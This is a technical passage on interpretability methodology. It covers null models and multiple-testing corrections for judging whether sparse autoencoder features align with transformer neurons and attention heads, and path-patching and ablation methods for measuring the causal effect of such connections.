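
The spread around this level does differ between neurons and heads. Wang derives an exact variance for the squared coefficient, which for a single feature simplifies to

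$$\text{Var}[C_Q^2] = \frac{2}{d(d+2)}\left(\sum_k p_k^2 - \frac{1}{d}\right)$$

where $p_k$ is again the fraction of the head's squared gain in direction *k*. A neuron has all its gain in one direction, so the sum is 1 and the spread is as wide as possible. A head that responds equally to 256 directions averages over all of them, the sum is 1/256, and nearly every random vector scores between 0.019 and 0.023. A score of 0.03 would then be 13 standard deviations above the mean. For a neuron, about 15% of random directions score at least 0.03.

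Z-scores help to compare readers, but they need careful interpretation because Wang calculates them from the squared coefficient. For the neuron with a cosine of 0.10, the squared version gives a z-score of 15.6 instead of 4.8. On a normal curve, 15.6 would imply a probability below one in $10^{50}$, but the true probability is one in 660,000 because the squared cosine has a much longer upper tail. The squared cosine also can't be negative, so the lowest possible z-score is about −0.7, for a neuron exactly perpendicular to the feature. Wang therefore uses z-scores for pairs of heads, where the null distribution is close to normal, and counts the pairs beyond a given cosine for neurons.

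### The best of nine thousand neurons

Nobody who looks for a feature's readers stops at one neuron. They score every neuron in the layer and report the largest cosine, which has a different chance distribution from a cosine picked in advance. If a single random cosine exceeds $t$ in size with probability $P(t)$, and the cosines are independent, the probability that the largest of $N$ stays below $t$ is

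$$(1 - P(t))^N \approx e^{-N P(t)}$$

Setting this to one half gives the median of the largest cosine, and setting it to 0.95 gives a value that chance would exceed only 5% of the time. Wang uses the same calculation for pairs of neurons. With Gemma 2 2B's dimensions it gives:

| Scores compared | Number of cosines | Median of the largest | Chance exceeds this 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature, one neuron | 1 | 0.014 | 0.041 |
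| One feature, every neuron in a layer | 9,216 | 0.082 | 0.094 |
| One feature, gate and up-projection weights of every neuron | 18,432 | 0.086 | 0.097 |
| Whole dictionary, every neuron in a layer | 150,994,944 | 0.122 | 0.130 |

How surprising a cosine of 0.10 is depends on how many pairs were searched, which differs in each row. For one neuron chosen beforehand, a random direction has a 1 in 660,000 chance of reaching it. As the best match in a layer of 9,216 neurons, it is mildly surprising, since about 1.4% of random directions would be that close to at least one neuron. Across the whole dictionary, about 230 pairs would reach it by chance, so one such pair is not evidence of alignment. The common mistake is to search for the best neuron and then quote the probability from the top row. The largest real cosine should instead be compared with the largest cosine of each random vector.

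The values in the table rise slowly because the largest chance cosine among $N$ pairs in $d$ dimensions grows roughly as $\sqrt{2\ln N/d}$. Multiplying the number of pairs by 16,384 raises the median of this largest cosine by less than 50%. Searching many pairs produces much higher chance cosines when there are few dimensions. Cai and colleagues calculate that among 50 random directions in 30 dimensions, the closest pair may have a cosine of about 0.6 by chance.

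The formula assumes independent cosines, but Cai and colleagues point out that the cosines among a set of random vectors are independent only in pairs. *On the distribution of angles between the N shortest vectors* (2010) describes how this dependence disappears as the dimension grows, for a fixed number of vectors. Here there are more vectors than dimensions, and the neurons are trained rather than random. The 5% column needs neither independence nor random neurons. The expected number of cosines beyond $t$ is $N P(t)$ however the cosines depend on one another, and the chance of finding at least one can't exceed that number. The cutoffs are therefore safe but may be higher than necessary. If many neurons point in nearly the same direction, a random vector has fewer distinct directions to match, and the true cutoff is lower.

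A simulation can estimate how much alignment random vectors would show. It draws a random direction, computes its cosine with each of the model's actual 9,216 neurons, records the largest absolute value, and repeats. The same method works for attention heads, where the full distribution has no simple formula.

### What a thousand simulated vectors can show

Suppose a feature's best cosine beats the best cosine of all 1,000 simulated vectors. It is tempting to report a p-value of zero, or "p < 0.001" and imply much less. But if the feature were itself a random direction, it would be one of 1,001 equivalent vectors, and the probability that it came out on top would be 1/1,001. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, give the general rule. If *b* of *m* simulated scores are at least as large as the real one, the p-value is

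$$p = \frac{b+1}{m+1}$$

*Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves the corresponding result for permutation tests and sets out when it holds. With 1,000 random vectors, the p-value can't go below 0.000999 however far ahead the real feature is, so a best cosine of 0.15 would get the same p-value as one of 0.60. The exact formula is more informative for neurons. It puts the chance that a random direction reaches a cosine of 0.15 with any neuron in the layer at no more than about four in a billion.

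The difference between a p-value of zero and one of 0.001 hardly matters for a single feature, but it matters a great deal when testing a whole dictionary. Phipson and Smyth describe a study of 30,000 genes with 1,000 permutations for each. Even if no gene had any effect, around 30 would have a more extreme result than all their permutations, and their p-values of zero would remain significant after any correction for multiple testing. With 16,384 SAE features, about 16 would show more alignment than all 1,000 of their random vectors by chance.

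The Bonferroni correction, the strictest in common use, divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. For a 5% chance of even one false positive among 16,384 features, each p-value would have to be below 0.000003, which takes at least 328,000 simulated vectors. One pool of that size can serve the whole dictionary, because under this null model every feature is compared with the same readers and has the same distribution of random scores. Fitting a normal curve to the mean and standard deviation of 1,000 simulated maxima is not a reliable way to estimate such small probabilities, because the distribution of maxima is skewed towards high values.

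### Accepting some false positives

A researcher who wants a list of candidates for further testing may not mind if a few are wrong. False-discovery-rate control limits the expected fraction of wrong entries on the list. The usual method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest *k* for which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{kq}{m}$$

and accepts the first *k*. With $q$ = 0.05, about 5% of the accepted entries should be false on average, or fewer, provided the p-values are right and not too awkwardly dependent. An entry counts as false here if its alignment is no better than a random direction's, whether or not it has a causal effect.

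The cosine cutoff falls as more neurons qualify. When one feature is compared with 9,216 neurons, a single qualifying neuron must have a cosine of at least about 0.094, practically the same as the Bonferroni cutoff. If a hundred neurons qualify, the hundredth needs a p-value of at most 0.00054, or a cosine of at least 0.072. Chance would produce about five neurons above that cutoff, or 5% of the hundred.

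The floor on simulated p-values also applies here, so with 1,000 random vectors for each of 16,384 features, the procedure accepts nothing unless at least 328 features beat all their random vectors. If only twenty features had real connections, the procedure would miss them all, however strong the connections were.

### Most head pairs in a trained model are far from chance

Wang applied this kind of null model to seven whole transformers: three sizes of GPT-2, three of Pythia (the largest with 6.9 billion parameters), and GPT-Neo-125M. The number of possible writer–reader pairs ranges from about 630 million in GPT-2 small to 130 billion in Pythia-6.9B. Because a head writes along many directions, Wang replaced the random vector with a random rotation, which turns the writer's directions together relative to the reader's and keeps the gains on both sides. The mean of $C^2$ is still exactly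 $1/d$, and its variance again has a closed form, so Wang didn't need to simulate the null distribution. As a check, Wang ran 500 random rotations on GPT-2 and got the same percentages to within 0.1 percentage points.

As a calibration test, the same measurement was made on models with random weights. About 2–3% of head pairs were more than two standard deviations above chance, and about as many were that far below it. A normal distribution would have 2.3% on each side.

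After training, between 70% and 89% of head pairs in the models are more than two standard deviations from chance, many of them below it. These figures are averaged over the three ways one head can feed another (through the later head's queries, keys or values). In GPT-2 small, 55% of pairs on the key side are above chance and 34% are below, while on the value side 25% are above and 65% are below. Wang calls the pairs below chance avoidant, because the later head's reading directions are closer to perpendicular to the earlier head's output than random ones would be. Avoidant pairs appear later in training than pairs above chance. In Pythia-160m, 61% of key-side pairs were above chance after 1,000 steps and almost none were below, but by the end of training 27% were below.

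These z-scores are large partly because the null distribution is so narrow. They show that the alignment isn't an accident, but they are a poor measure of its strength. For example, Wang reports that head 7 in layer 4 and head 10 in layer 8 of GPT-2 small have a z-score of 15.7, and that two perfectly perpendicular heads with the same gains would have −36. These two numbers imply that the pair's coupling coefficient is about 0.043, one fifth higher than the 0.036 expected by chance.

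Pairs of neurons look quite different. Most of GPT-2 small's 623 million neuron pairs are at chance, and the spread of their cosines is within 3% of the theoretical value. The excess is all in the tail:

| Cosine, in size, above | Pairs expected by chance | Pairs in trained GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | about 18,000 | 511,605 |
| 0.20 | 14 | 140,927 |
| 0.30 | 0.00000001 | 26,100 |
| 0.50 | practically none | 2,066 |

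Dividing the second column by the third gives a rough false-discovery rate. Chance would account for about 4% of the pairs at a cutoff of 0.15 and 0.01% at 0.20. So a random-vector test can separate a small group of neuron pairs from the rest, which it can't do for heads. Wang also found that neurons in pairs above 0.5 tend to be active together on ordinary text, with a median absolute correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.03 for random pairs. This could happen even if neither neuron affects the other.

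The random-rotation null is nearly useless for choosing connections between heads. In GPT-2 small, more than 13,000 of the 28,512 possible head-to-head connections (47%) are at least two standard deviations above chance. One of the best-known circuits that researchers have traced by hand in this model, which works out which person a sentence is about to name, involves only about two dozen heads. A connection within that circuit would probably score above chance, but so would thousands outside it.

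Wang therefore selects connections by comparing each pair with other trained pairs that have the same type of connection and the same number of layers between them. A pair's score is its distance from the group's median, divided by a measure of spread that extreme values barely affect. Using the ordinary mean and standard deviation instead would have removed 61% of the selected connections. With false-discovery control at 5%, 1,051 of the 28,512 remain. The 5% depends on the assumption that most pairs in a group are ordinary and that their scores follow a normal curve. Wang doesn't select connections from the token embedding this way, because nearly every head reads the embedding and there is no ordinary majority to compare with.

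Wang's census didn't include SAE features, so it doesn't establish how many of them beat random vectors. Many probably do. Training shaped the readers' weights to use the residual stream, and the SAE's decoder directions were fitted to the same stream, whose activity is concentrated in some directions more than others. The decoder directions should therefore align with the readers' weights better than random vectors do, even where no feature has a special relationship with any reader. If a feature beats 1,000 random vectors on some head's query side, many unrelated features may do so too.

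## Which comparisons are stricter than random vectors?

Uniformly random vectors favour no direction in the residual stream, whereas activations, SAE features and probably many readers favour some directions over others. Researchers call this anisotropy. A stricter null model uses comparison vectors with some of the same anisotropy, so that a feature can't outscore them just by favouring the same directions as everything else.

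### How much alignment comes from uneven variance

Record the stream at many tokens and compute its covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which contains the variance along every direction. Then draw a vector $v$ from a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance $\Sigma$, and compare it with a reader's weights $r$. The average squared dot product and the average squared length are

$$\mathbb{E}[(r \cdot v)^2] = r^\top \Sigma r, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\lVert v\rVert^2] = \text{tr}\,\Sigma$$

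where the trace $\text{tr}\,\Sigma$ is the total variance. Dividing one by the other gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\cos^2] \approx \frac{r^\top \Sigma r}{\lVert r\rVert^2\, \text{tr}\,\Sigma}$$

This is approximate because the average of a ratio isn't the ratio of the averages, but the error is small unless a handful of directions hold nearly all the variance. The formula is easier to read in terms of the principal directions of $\Sigma$. If $\pi_k$ is the fraction of the total variance along direction *k*, and $\rho_k$ the fraction of the reader's squared weight there, then

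$$\mathbb{E}[\cos^2] \approx \sum_k \pi_k \rho_k$$

With equal variance in all directions, every $\pi_k$ is $1/d$ and the sum is $1/d$, the chance level for uniform vectors.

Suppose that 10 of Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions hold half the variance in equal parts, and that a neuron has 20% of its squared input weight in those ten. Each of the ten holds a share $\pi_k$ = 0.05 of the variance, so together they contribute 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.010. The other 2,294 dimensions add 0.0002. The typical cosine for covariance-matched vectors is the square root of the total, about 0.10, compared with 0.021 for uniformly random vectors. About three in ten covariance-matched vectors would reach a cosine of 0.10 with this neuron, compared with one in 660,000 uniformly random vectors.

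The typical cosine depends heavily on how much of the reader's weight lies in the ten dominant dimensions. If the neuron had 5% of its squared weight there, the typical cosine would be about 0.05. If it had none, the figure would be 0.015, which is lower than for uniform vectors. A covariance-matched null is therefore more lenient than the uniform one for a reader that has almost no weight in the dominant dimensions.

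We have to measure how far real readers share the stream's unevenness. The cosines between pairs of neurons in GPT-2 small have almost exactly the spread that uniform vectors would give, which suggests that unevenness matters little for most of those pairs. But Wang acknowledges that the uniform comparison produces too many positives when directions are uneven. For one feature and one neuron, computing $r^\top \Sigma r$ shows how far the neuron shares the stream's unevenness, and it takes almost no compute.

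One can draw the vectors without computing a square root of $\Sigma$ by subtracting the mean from a large sample of recorded activations, multiplying each by its own standard normal number, and adding the results. Dividing the sum by the square root of the number of activations gives a vector with the sample's covariance, though the cosine is the same without this division.

It matters which covariance one matches. The covariance of activations gives most weight to features that fire often and strongly, so a few nearly always-on features can dominate it. A null for decoder directions could instead use the directions themselves, scaled to length one and averaged as

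$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i d_i d_i^\top$$

For any reader $r$, $r^\top D r / \lVert r\rVert^2$ equals the mean squared cosine between $r$ and the dictionary's features. Vectors drawn with covariance $D$ therefore have about the same average alignment with $r$ as real features do. Their alignments have a thinner tail, however, if a few real features match $r$ unusually well, and those are the features a search for connections is meant to find.

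### Sensitive directions and their baselines

Uniform random directions first proved to be a weak baseline in related work that tests whether SAE features have properties other directions lack. *Feature targeted LLC estimation distinguishes SAE features* used the local learning coefficient, which measures how tightly a function constrains the model's weights. SAE features scored higher than random directions on average, and one variant clearly separated the vast majority of the features studied. However, the very uneven covariance of activations weakens this evidence, because a random direction differs from an SAE feature in how much activations normally vary along it, whether or not the feature is otherwise special. Combinations of SAE features, or directions from one real activation to another, would make a fairer comparison.

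Sensitive-direction experiments push a model's activations a little way along a chosen direction and measure how much the next-token probabilities change. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, found that SAE reconstruction errors no longer had a pathologically large effect when compared with a better baseline, an improved set of perturbation directions. They also found that features from sparser SAEs, which have fewer features active at a time, changed the output more. So even a comparison between two sets of real features should match the sparsity of their SAEs, since sparsity can account for some of the difference.

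Features may also differ from other directions in a way that doesn't depend on which later component reads them. If a model computes with more features than it has dimensions, theory predicts that it must correct errors in a way that favours feature directions over generic ones. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) examine this prediction, which they describe as previously untested, in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*. If it holds broadly, later layers will treat nearly any real feature differently from a random vector. Beating random vectors would then show only that a direction is a feature, not that it connects to head 7.

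### Real features and real activations

The most direct test of whether a feature has a special connection to a reader compares it with other features from the same SAE. The test uses a few hundred features that fire about as often and have similar decoder lengths, and counts how many have a cosine with the reader at least as large as the original feature's. These matched features share everything that SAE training and the stream's geometry give to features in general. A cosine of at least 0.15 with one neuron has less than a one-in-a-trillion chance under the uniform null, but if 9 of 499 matched features also reach 0.15, the p-value from this test is 10/500, or 0.02.

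Each of the matched properties has its own reason:

- **Layer.** The stream's geometry drifts with depth, so features from different layers have different typical alignments with the same reader. Using one SAE takes care of this.
- **Firing rate.** SAEs learn frequent features better than rare ones, so the decoder direction of a rare feature may be noisier and less aligned with everything.
- **Norm.** The cosine ignores the decoder's length, but a score based on the feature's actual contribution does not. Where an SAE fixes every decoder at length one, the typical activation is the quantity to match.

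A large dictionary can produce near-parallel features, which share the later components that read them, so the experimenter needs to decide in advance whether to keep these features in the comparison set. Keeping them can make a strong connection look ordinary, but removing too many similar features makes the test easier to pass. The same problem arises when a head really does read hundreds of features, because none of them stands out from the others.

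Differences between real activations keep the stream's structure without relying on the dictionary. Each difference is the stream vector at one token minus the stream vector at a token from an unrelated text. The subtraction cancels whatever is common to all activations, including the decoder's constant vector, and the result has covariance $2\Sigma$. It therefore has the same average alignment with a reader as covariance-matched vectors, but it comes from activations the model produces.

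However, each difference mixes hundreds of features, which dilutes single connections. For example, if a neuron has a cosine of 0.5 with one feature, and that feature accounts for 1% of the difference's squared length, the feature contributes only 0.05 to the cosine between the difference and the neuron. So a feature can easily align with a reader better than activation differences do and still align less well than many other features. A rejection means only that the feature aligns with the reader better than ordinary changes in the stream do.

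### Rotations and shuffles

A randomly rotated dictionary gives the same null as uniformly random vectors when the test involves one feature and one reader. This control applies the same random rotation to every decoder direction, which preserves all the angles between features and breaks their relation to the model. But each rotated feature, taken alone, is a uniformly random direction.

A rotated dictionary does help with totals. Suppose the score is the number of feature–neuron pairs in a layer with a cosine above 0.10, and chance would produce about 230. If the pairs were independent, this count would vary by about 15 from one random draw to the next, and a count of 290 would look far above chance. If features come in tight clusters of ten that pass or miss the threshold together, the count varies by about 48 and 290 is unremarkable. A rotated dictionary keeps these clusters, so it gives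 the right spread.

We can make the comparison stricter by restricting the rotation. We write every decoder direction in terms of the principal directions of $\Sigma$ and flip the sign of each coordinate at random, using the same flips for the whole dictionary. Each feature keeps the same amount of its length in each principal direction, and only the way the pieces combine changes. If a feature lies entirely along one principal direction, though, flipping can't change the size of its cosine with anything, so the test can never reject.

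The same reasoning applies to readers. Rotating a neuron's weights at random again gives the uniform null. Shuffling the weights keeps their values but changes which coordinate each belongs to. If both vectors are first centred by subtracting their means, the mean squared cosine after shuffling is exactly $1/(d-1)$, which is almost the same as the uniform value. Shuffling is therefore no stricter on average, although it can produce a heavier tail when both vectors have one or two very large entries. It also moves large weights away from coordinates where the stream may have unusually large values, which removes some of the anisotropy that the null should keep.

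For an attention head, shuffling or rotating the columns of $W_Q$ and $W_K$ separately would change the attention scores arbitrarily. The rotation should instead act on the stream side of the combined matrix $W_Q W_K^\top$, which preserves the matrix's gains. Swapping the reader for another trained reader of the same type in the same layer keeps more of what training produced, and tests whether the feature aligns just as well with the replacement.

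### Features from a model that never learned anything

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) asked whether SAEs would find interpretable features in a transformer with random weights. They trained SAEs on Pythia models of 70 million to about 7 billion parameters, using the trained version of each model and three random versions. For the first random version, they replaced all the weights, including the token embeddings, with Gaussian noise of matching mean and variance. For the second, they did the same but kept the trained token embeddings. The third was the model before training. As another control, they gave the trained model a new random embedding at every token, so that no word had a consistent vector. They then had a language model explain 100 features from each SAE and tested whether it could use the explanations to identify where each feature was active.

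The explanations worked about as well for the random models as for the trained one, and much better than for the noise control. One clear difference was that features in the random models tended to respond to a single token or a few, while features in the trained model's later layers responded to a wider range of tokens. Heap and colleagues suggested that text already has sparse structure which random layers preserve, or that random layers add some of their own. They left open which effect matters more.

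An SAE trained on a random model can serve as a null for wiring, but how strict it is depends on the choice of readers. If the readers also come from the random model, the null is no stricter than random vectors. The SAE's directions depend on the text and the earlier layers, while a later reader's weights at initialisation are independent of both and point in a uniformly random direction. The cosines therefore have exactly the same distribution as cosines with random vectors. This agrees with the result that head pairs in untrained models are at chance level.

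Comparing the random model's features with the *trained* model's readers is a stricter test, especially when the random model keeps the trained embeddings. Its features can then represent individual tokens in the same directions as the trained model does, and most trained heads read those directions. A feature that beats this null has more alignment than token identity alone would provide. Heap and colleagues did not measure alignment with any reader. Their result implies that sensible labels on both ends of a connection are weak support for a wiring claim, because features can have sensible labels even in a model with no learned connections.

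### SAEs with random directions

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) went further in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* by keeping the trained model and randomising the SAE. They trained SAEs on activations from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, using 500 million tokens of web text. Alongside normal SAEs, they trained versions with a frozen random decoder, versions with a frozen random encoder, and "soft-frozen" versions whose decoder directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.

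The researchers then ran four tests. Explained variance measures how accurate the reconstruction is, with 1 being perfect. In the labelling test, a language model described each feature and predicted which texts would activate it. Probing measures how well the single best feature predicts a concept such as sentiment. For causal editing, the researchers transferred feature values from one word to another, for example from "Tokyo" to "Paris", and checked whether the model then placed Paris in Japan without changing what else it outputs about the city. The causal editing score averages how well the edit changes the target fact and how well it preserves the others.

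These are averages over three training runs for one SAE architecture at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with about 160 features active per token:

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Random decoder, covariance-matched | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Random decoder, uniform | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |
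| Random encoder, uniform | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The soft-frozen version of this SAE scored 0.88 on labelling, and the fully trained one scored 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match trained SAEs, so the usual tests can't show that an SAE has found meaningful features.

This overstates the result somewhat. The headline figures use the best baseline for each test separately, and no single baseline matches the trained SAE on all of them. Across all models and architectures tested, trained SAEs were significantly better in 30 of 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. With only three runs each, the remaining comparisons are weak evidence that the baselines perform equally well. An edit that changes nothing also scores 0.5 on causal editing, because the score averages 0 for changing the target fact and 1 for preserving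 everything else. At layer 19 and in Llama, the trained SAEs themselves score only 0.51 to 0.53, so a baseline could hardly do much worse. At layer 12, where the trained SAE does well, fully random decoders lose most of its advantage over making no change.

The soft-frozen version does perform comparably, but its directions are much less random than a cosine of 0.8 suggests. A unit vector with that cosine to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with any perpendicular direction, including a neuron's input weights, which is nearly thirty times the chance level. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a soft-frozen direction has almost no chance of being able to match an arbitrary feature exactly. But a partial match is more than enough to affect weight-level connections, so only the fully frozen decoder is a clean null for alignment.

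A frozen decoder adds no new comparison for the cosine. Its uniform version is the uniform null, and its covariance-matched version is the covariance-matched null, with $\Sigma$ estimated from 100,000 tokens. The covariance-matched version explains more variance, 0.57 against 0.43, which shows that matching the covariance captures something real about the activations. The frozen SAE also adds an encoder that has learned when to switch each random direction on. Its features have firing rates, activation sizes and often plausible labels, so one can ablate them on real text and measure how large an effect a random direction produces through the same reader.

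Korznikov and colleagues didn't examine connections to later components either. Their results still apply to any weight score, because the score multiplies the reader by the decoder direction, and good performance on the usual tests doesn't show that this direction is right. They demonstrated this with synthetic data whose 3,200 true feature directions were known. When some features were much rarer than others, three of four SAE architectures recovered 7–9% of the true features and the fourth recovered 43%, almost exclusively the most frequent ones, although all four reconstructed the data fairly well. A weight score intended for an unrecovered feature would measure the connection from some other direction.

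### A null fitted to the scores themselves

One can estimate the null from the real scores instead of generating comparison vectors. One computes the cosines of all 16,384 features with a given reader, fits a normal curve to the middle of the distribution, and identifies the features that lie too far out in the tails. This works if most features have no special relationship with that reader. Wang selected connections between heads this way, and in GPT-2 small the cutoffs were 2.8 to 3.2 standard deviations above the median.

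Wang estimated the curve's width in two ways, both barely affected by strong connections. One selected 1,051 connections and the other 987. All but one of the 987 were also among the 1,051, so the choice of estimator made little difference.

Such a fit uses the same scores as a comparison with other SAE features, but the normal curve allows p-values far smaller than one over the number of features. Those p-values are reliable only if ordinary scores follow the curve into the tails, where there are few ordinary scores to test this. If a reader uses a large share of the dictionary's features, the middle of the distribution includes real connections, which the method counts as background. A rejection therefore shows that a pair is exceptional for its type, but a connection may exist even without a rejection.

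### When a null removes the connection itself

All the stricter nulls share this risk to some degree. They assume that alignment along common directions is a byproduct of geometry, but training may have made a direction common because many components use it to communicate.

Wang's results show that directions read by nearly every component are not just background. He added up the coupling of every head's query, key, value and output maps, and of the embedding matrices, to find the ten residual stream directions that the model as a whole uses most. From these he chose the two that carried the most information about position compared with token identity. Deleting those two directions throughout the network destroyed 82–96% of the ability to copy repeated text in six models, while deleting two random directions destroyed at most 3%. Deleting the chosen directions also raised the loss on ordinary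 text by 1.3 to 9.7 nats, so in some of the models it damaged much more than copying.

Wang also deleted the top two principal directions of the activations, which reduced copying by 42% to 89%. Covariance-matched random vectors vary most along these directions, so a feature that acted on a head through them could have a large effect and still look ordinary by comparison.

It helps to split the score by dimension. If a feature has a cosine of 0.15 with the earlier neuron that has 20% of its squared weight in ten dominant dimensions, 0.12 might come from those ten dimensions and 0.03 from the rest. For covariance-matched vectors, the first part would typically be 0.10 and the second 0.013. The smaller part is therefore more unusual, at 2.3 standard deviations compared with 1.2, but the larger part supplies four-fifths of what the feature adds to the neuron's input, regardless of the null model.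 A null model can show whether an alignment is unusual, and an unusual alignment is a better sign of a connection specific to that feature, but the feature's effect on the neuron's input depends on the sum of both parts.

| Comparison | What it preserves | What a rejection means |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance-matched vectors | Variance along each direction | More alignment than uneven variance explains |
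| Matched features from the same SAE | What learned features have in common, plus firing rate and norm | This feature stands out from its peers |
| Differences between real activations | The mixtures of features that occur on real text | More alignment than ordinary changes in the stream |
| Rotated dictionary | Angles between features | The dictionary as a whole fits the reader; for one feature, same as uniform vectors |
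| Rotated or shuffled reader | A head's gains, or a neuron's set of weights | Orientation matters; about as lenient as uniform vectors |
| SAE on a random model, trained readers | Structure from text and, if kept, token embeddings | More alignment than those provide |
| SAE with a frozen random decoder | Learned firing on random directions | For cosines, same as the vectors used; for ablations, the learned direction matters |
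| Normal curve fitted to the bulk | Typical scores for that type of pair | The pair is exceptional for its type |

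## How is the causal effect of a connection measured?

An alignment can beat every null model and still make no difference on real text. Testing whether it matters requires running the model, changing the feature and seeing what else changes. Researchers use "ablating the feature" for two different experiments. The first removes the feature from the residual stream, so every later component loses it. Testing a particular connection requires the second, which removes the feature only from the input of one chosen reader.

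### Removing the feature from the whole stream

The stream is again $x = b + \sum_i z_i d_i + e$, with $e$ for the reconstruction error. To ablate feature $i$, we replace its activation $z_i$ with some other value $\tilde z_i$, often zero, and leave everything else alone:

$$x' = x + (\tilde z_i - z_i)\,d_i$$

We then let the rest of the model run. Let $m$ be a number computed from the output, such as the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a wrong one. The total effect is

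$$\text{TE}_i = m(x') - m(x)$$

The error $e$ is still in $x'$. Decoding the remaining features and putting the result into the stream would delete $e$ as well. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) kept the error for this reason in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. With their SAEs for the small model Pythia-70M, replacing the residual stream with its reconstruction raises the next-token loss by 0.24 to 0.58 nats, depending on the layer, even when no feature is removed. If we removed a feature and $e$ together and compared that run with the unmodified model, we would count the effect of deleting $e$ as part of the feature's effect.

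The total effect combines every route from the feature to the output. Suppose removing the feature from one head's query lowers $m$ by 2, removing it from one neuron's input raises $m$ by 2, and removing it from any other reader leaves $m$ unchanged. If these effects add, the total is zero even though both connections work. A total effect of −2 can also occur when there is no effect through the head we were interested in.

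### Removing it from one reader

Let $s_r$ be the stream as reader $r$ receives it in an ordinary run, which is $x$ plus everything that the layers in between have added. The effect of the connection from feature $i$ to reader $r$ is

$$\text{PE}_{i \to r} = m\big(\text{do}(s_r \leftarrow s_r + (\tilde z_i - z_i)\,d_i)\big) - m(x)$$

The do-notation means that we set this input directly and recompute everything after it. The edit applies only to the copy of the stream that $r$ reads. All other readers receive the original stream, except for any changes caused by $r$'s new output. The error $e$ also stays in place because it is part of $s_r$. For a head, the reader can be the query map alone at one position, while the key and value maps still read the unedited stream.

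This is a form of path patching, which *APP* (2025) describes as one of the most widely used techniques for finding circuits. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) gives the general construction. When several paths share a component, each path gets its own copy of that component, and the experimenter changes only the copies on the chosen path. The result is a deterministic version of what Judea Pearl, a theorist of causal inference, called a path-specific effect.

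The method takes more steps when the sender is an attention head. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced the procedure under this name in *Interpretability in the Wild* (this is not the Wang who defined the coupling coefficient). They run the model on an original sentence and on an altered one. In a third run, they give the sender its output from the altered sentence, hold all other heads at their original outputs, and record the receiver's query. In a fourth run, they insert this query and measure the logits. Because they recompute the MLPs in the third run, their "direct" paths can pass through MLPs. Subtracting $z_i d_i$ from $s_r$ excludes those routes, which suits a test of a weight score because $d_i W_Q$ also describes only the direct path.

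Path patching can also distinguish two circuits that look the same under ordinary patching. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) gives an example with three components, A, B and C. In the first circuit, A affects C only through B. In the second, A affects C directly, while B reads A and boosts or partly cancels the signal.

We can handle normalisation in two ways after editing the stream. We can recompute the stream's size before the reader divides by it, as the model would, or keep the original size, which isolates the change along $d_i$. The two versions should agree closely for a strong connection. If the effect disappears when we keep the original size, it came from rescaling the rest of the stream.

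### What to record, and in what order

A path-patching experiment can measure a change at five points between the reader's input and the model's behaviour, but a change at one point may not reach the next. For example, a head might attend to two tokens with scores of 2 and 0. Removing the feature makes both scores 0, which changes the attention pattern from (0.88, 0.12) to (0.5, 0.5). If the head writes 3 from the first token and 1 from the second, its output falls from 2.76 to 2. If it writes 3 from either token, its output stays at 3. Even in the first case, if the output contributes directly to a logit difference of 4, the fall of 0.76 doesn't change the model's top answer.

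| Recorded quantity | What a change establishes | What may still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Query, or the input to a neuron's nonlinearity | The reader's weights respond to the feature | Any change after the softmax or nonlinearity |
| Attention pattern, or neuron activation | A local effect | For a head, a change in what it writes |
| Reader's output | The reader adds something different to the stream | A response by later components |
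| Logits | The model's output depends on this connection for these inputs | A different answer |
| Task behaviour | The connection helps or harms performance on this task | Any effect on other tasks |

A non-zero weight score nearly guarantees the effect in the first row, so measuring it mainly checks that the code works. For neurons, the third row adds little because a neuron's output is its activation times fixed weights. The order of the rows also helps catch errors in the experiment. If only one head's query was edited and its attention pattern didn't change, the logits can't change either, so any change in them means the code has edited something else.

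Wang and colleagues followed one connection through most of these stages in GPT-2 small. The model reads a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to someone, and it should continue with "Mary". Attention heads called Name Movers attend to a name and copy it to the output. Four earlier heads feed the Name Movers' queries. The researchers replaced only what these four heads contributed to the queries, using values from sentences with three unrelated names. The Name Movers then attended more to "John" and less to "Mary", and the logit difference between the names fell. This shows that the connection has a local effect on the Name Movers and, through them, an effect on the logits.

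They also tested what the four heads transmit. The logit difference averages 3.55. It fell to 1.77 when they patched in the four heads' outputs from sentences that reversed the information about which name was repeated, and to −0.99 when they reversed the information about where that name first appeared. So the position mattered more than the name itself. These experiments changed the heads' whole outputs, not just their contribution to the Name Movers' queries, so they are better evidence about the signal's content than about the path it takes.

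### What to put in the feature's place

An ablation replaces a feature's activation with another value, $\tilde z_i$. Zero ablation uses $\tilde z_i = 0$, mean ablation uses the feature's average activation over a set of texts, and resample ablation uses its activation on another input. Steering sets the activation to a chosen value, often far above or below its usual range.

Zero is a normal value for an SAE feature, which is inactive on most tokens, but an attention head almost never outputs a vector of zeros. Wang and colleagues used mean ablation for heads because they found that zero ablation gave noisy results. They suggested that later components might rely on a head's average output as a constant.

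The mean depends on which texts and tokens it is taken over. If a feature is active on 1% of tokens, with an average activation of 10, its mean over all tokens is 0.1, and mean ablation is almost the same as zero ablation. Its mean over only the tokens where it is active is 10, and mean ablation then removes only the variation between those tokens. Wang and colleagues took their means from sentences with three different names because one name always occurs twice in their original sentences, and a mean over those would have retained the information that a name was repeated.

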